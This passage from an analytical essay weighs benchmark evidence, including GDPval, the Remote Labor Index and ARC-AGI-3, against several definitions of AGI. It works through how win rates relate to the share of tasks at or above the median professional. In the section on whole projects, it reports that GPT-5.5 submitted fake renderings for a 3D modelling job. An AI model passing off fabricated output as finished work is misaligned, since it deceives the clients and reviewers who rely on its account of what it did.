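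It is also unclear why Astra should be the first AGI if overall performance is what counts. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages a set of benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its average would have to call those three models AGI too.

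By November newer models had overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and puts GPT-6 Astra level with the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The evidence for each rule therefore comes from different models at different dates, which weakens every verdict below.

### GDPval and what a win rate measures

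OpenAI's GDPval tests something like the charter's "economically valuable work". It covers 44 occupations, from software engineers and nurses to film editors, social workers and concierges, in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that experts compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good. OpenAI then averages the model's win rate across the occupations, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

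Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the first results, from 2025: 47.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 38.8 for GPT-5 and 12.4 for the older GPT-4o. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, with ties counted as wins.

It is tempting to read 84.9 per cent as the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 outperforms a typical professional, but a win rate is a different quantity. Suppose a grader compares the system's work on task *i* with the work of a professional chosen at random. The system wins if it happens to face someone whose work is worse. The proportion of professionals whose work is worse is the system's percentile *q*ᵢ, so its chance of winning is also *q*ᵢ. Averaged over all tasks with weights *w*ᵢ,

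win rate = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ.

This is the mean percentile, the area under the share curve. The share of tasks on which the system beats the median professional is S(50), the curve's height at the 50th percentile. Two hypothetical profiles over ten equally weighted tasks show how much these two measures can differ.

| Profile | Five tasks | Other five tasks | Win rate | S(50) | S(90) |
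|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70th percentile | 70th percentile | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| D | 99th percentile | 41st percentile | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Neither profile beats the median professional on 70 per cent of the tasks. C beats the median on all of them, so it is Competent whatever share is required. D beats it on exactly half, which isn't "most".

When the mean percentile μ is the win rate, a high enough win rate guarantees a minimum value of S(50), by the earlier inequality S(*p*) ≥ (μ − *p*) / (1 − *p*). A mean below 81 rules out Expert level at a 90 per cent share.

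| Model | Wins or ties | Guaranteed share at or above the median | Could it be Expert at a 90% share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 70% | not ruled out |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 66% | not ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 61% | narrowly ruled out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 35% | ruled out |

Taken at face value, these figures put GPT-5.5 at or above the median on at least 70 per cent of GDPval's tasks, which satisfies "most" if the word means a majority. They don't establish 90 per cent, which would require a win rate of at least 95 per cent.

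Taking the results at face value means accepting how OpenAI treats ties. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.5 is guaranteed a majority of tasks when ties make up less than about 20 per cent of comparisons. That limit falls to about 10 per cent if a tie counts as a loss, which best fits the charter's word "outperform". OpenAI's launch table gives only the combined figure for wins and ties.

Grader errors work in the other direction. If graders couldn't tell which work was better in a fifth of the comparisons and picked at random, every win rate would move towards 50 per cent, and a measured 84.9 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 94 per cent. Small differences around the 81 per cent limit therefore don't mean much.

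To measure S(50) directly, testers would have to compare the system with several professionals on each task. A system at the 60th percentile on a task beats a randomly chosen professional 60 per cent of the time, so one comparison can't show whether the system is above or below the median.

GDPval also covers only part of the work in its occupations. It consists of self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and producing documents is a small part of what a concierge or a social worker does. Even a system that won every comparison would meet the charter's definition only if work of this kind made up more than half of all economically valuable work.

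OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December study, found that businesses' use of frontier models grew faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had gained more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, and with so few departments, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. This is weak support for treating GDPval as a measure of economic value.

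OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, and GDPval is its own measure of such work, but the company announced the AGI era without publishing a GDPval figure for Astra. EconoTimes (2026) noted the omission, and GDPval doesn't appear in the launch page's tables.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, produces far lower numbers. Its 240 projects are real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, product design, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which serves as the standard. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

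凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 update, gives acceptance rates of 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The best agent had managed 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the evaluation. Its rate corresponds to 35 accepted projects, so its rate on all 240 would be about 14.6 per cent if it failed every missing project and about 23.8 per cent if it passed them all.

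GPT-5.5 therefore scores 84.9 per cent on one measure of professional work and 6.3 per cent on another. The gap is too large to be explained by one measure being a mean and the other a count. If GPT-5.5 had a mean percentile of 84.9 on the freelance projects too, and only 6.3 per cent of its work was acceptable, then by the inequality above clients would have to set their standard at the 84th percentile of professionals or higher. They would be rejecting the work of five professionals out of six, and no freelance market could function like that. The projects must be much harder for the model than GDPval's tasks.

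Long projects are harder to complete because every step has to be right. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps with a probability of 76 per cent completes the whole project only 6 per cent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length, since 凤凰网 reports that the usual link between human working time and difficulty for AI, which holds in programming, does not hold there. Many of the projects require specialised design software and visual judgement. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling job, which a reviewer could detect only by checking the 3D model's geometry.

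The Center for AI Safety calibrated AI reviewers on older models for this kind of checking and found that they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. Any verdict on AGI that relies on AI reviewers to grade long projects could be wrong by as much.

Test conditions also affect the rates. In the July evaluation, agents had 24 hours per project. A second AI agent inspected their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other models had $50, so part of its lead may come from its larger budget.

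Agents' Last Exam falls between the two. It tests agents on complex professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its fields, like GDPval's, were chosen by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list of occupations.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 84.9% | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | – | 48.7% | 59.3% |
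| AutomationBench (office workflows) | – | 17.4% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% | 16.1% | – |

No model has a result on all four, and Astra has none on the two that compare a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI lists no human score beside Astra's 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, so that score could be a high or a low percentile. The best human attempts at the office tasks that Zhou and colleagues collected scored only 28 per cent, so a model that scored 40 per cent would have beaten them all.

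Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think the approach of GDPval and Agents' Last Exam is a mistake. They argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent when they introduced the benchmark in November. Choosing sectors this way is sensible for following the strongest models, but a benchmark that omits whole industries can't be used to judge a claim about most economically valuable work.

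The most recent evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 per cent on average, meeting about two thirds of the requirements in the marking scheme. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, but the tests show how a model can meet most requirements and still not do the job.

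### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and win in as few moves as possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connects the model to the games.

In the Standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories so that it could build on earlier work. The gap was widest when Astra was set to reason briefly. It scored 17.5 per cent in the Standard setup and 98.0 per cent with the adapter.

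ARC Prize will publish both scores. It uses the Standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because a person playing a game remembers the reasoning behind the last move without writing it down. Burnell and colleagues would also test the complete system, including the tools that come with it. Huxiu takes a middle position, treating 62.7 as closer to a measure of the model and 99.9 as a measure of the optimised system around it.

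The comparison with people is unusually good. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra beat this baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed about half as many moves on average. In a percentile-and-share rule, *p* is therefore 50 and the share is 96 per cent.

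The percentile among all players is probably higher, because ARC Prize left out people who gave up. If 60 of 100 players complete a level, the median finisher has done better than the 40 who didn't finish and half of the 60 who did, which puts them at about the 70th percentile of everyone who tried.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. "Any skill" makes this a minimum rule, so success at one kind of game can't satisfy it. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

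The result weakens one verdict that Aguilera Briones reached on the evidence of 2024 and 2025, that definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills didn't support a claim of AGI. Aguilera Briones noted that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved only 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles. Astra learned the rules of these newer and harder games in fewer moves than the typical successful player, so whether a claim of AGI meets those definitions would now be a much closer call.

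### What decides each verdict

For the Levels paper, the answer turns on how much weight whole projects carry. Suppose they make up a share *v* of the task universe, a system passes 16.1 per cent of them, as Fable 5 did, and it passes everything else. Its overall share is then

1 − 0.839 × *v*.

This share is above one half if whole projects carry less than 60 per cent of the weight, and it reaches 90 per cent only if they carry less than 12 per cent. The calculation is generous to the system, because a client may accept work that is worse than the median professional's.

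Fable 5's rate is also from July, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions. The best rate rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months, doubling about every three months. At that pace, it would have been close to 50 per cent by early December, and the weight allowed under a 90 per cent rule would rise to 20 per cent. This projection is very rough because some of the increase came from larger budgets and better supporting software.

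The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the easiest to judge, because one failed occupation is enough to block it, and the lowest share among occupations can't be higher than the average. Fable 5 averaged 16 per cent across the fields of the Remote Labor Index, so it must have scored 16 per cent or less in at least one of them. GDPval could be a second check if OpenAI published its results by occupation, since a true win rate below 81 per cent in any occupation would also rule a model out. GPT-5.5's average of 84.9 per cent is the most favourable evidence for current models, but its win rate could still be below 81 per cent in many occupations.

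No one has yet tested whether a system fits Burnell and colleagues' profile, which requires scoring above the human median on all ten cognitive faculties. Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five faculties where existing tests are weakest, according to Huxiu. A single score below the median would show that a system doesn't fit the profile. A system could plausibly fall short on learning, since Forrester observes that what Astra learned during the ARC games disappeared when the run ended.

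GPT-5 is the newest model with an official AGI Score, and it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Astra would probably do better than GPT-5 on working memory, since it scored at least 96 per cent on OpenAI's tests of finding details in very long texts. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work after its working memory fills up. But Hendrycks and colleagues treat such aids as workarounds for a missing ability, so the notes might not count towards its score for long-term storage.

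| Rule | Verdict on the evidence up to December 2026 | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Competent on more than half of tasks | Not measurable without a task list; probably met if the list resembles GDPval | Results against several skilled adults per task, on an agreed list |
| Levels of AGI, Competent on 90% of tasks | Not met by Fable 5 in July if whole projects carry more than 12% of the weight; not measurable for newer models | The weight of whole projects, and Remote Labor Index results for the latest models |
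| OpenAI's charter | Not measurable | The share of paid work, by hours or wages, that a system does better than people and without supervision |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not met by Fable 5 in July, and very probably not by newer models | The result in the weakest occupation |
| All ten faculties above the median | Not measurable | Tests with human baselines for the five faculties that lack good ones |
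| AGI Score of 100% | Not met by GPT-5; newer models have no official score | The mark for long-term memory storage |
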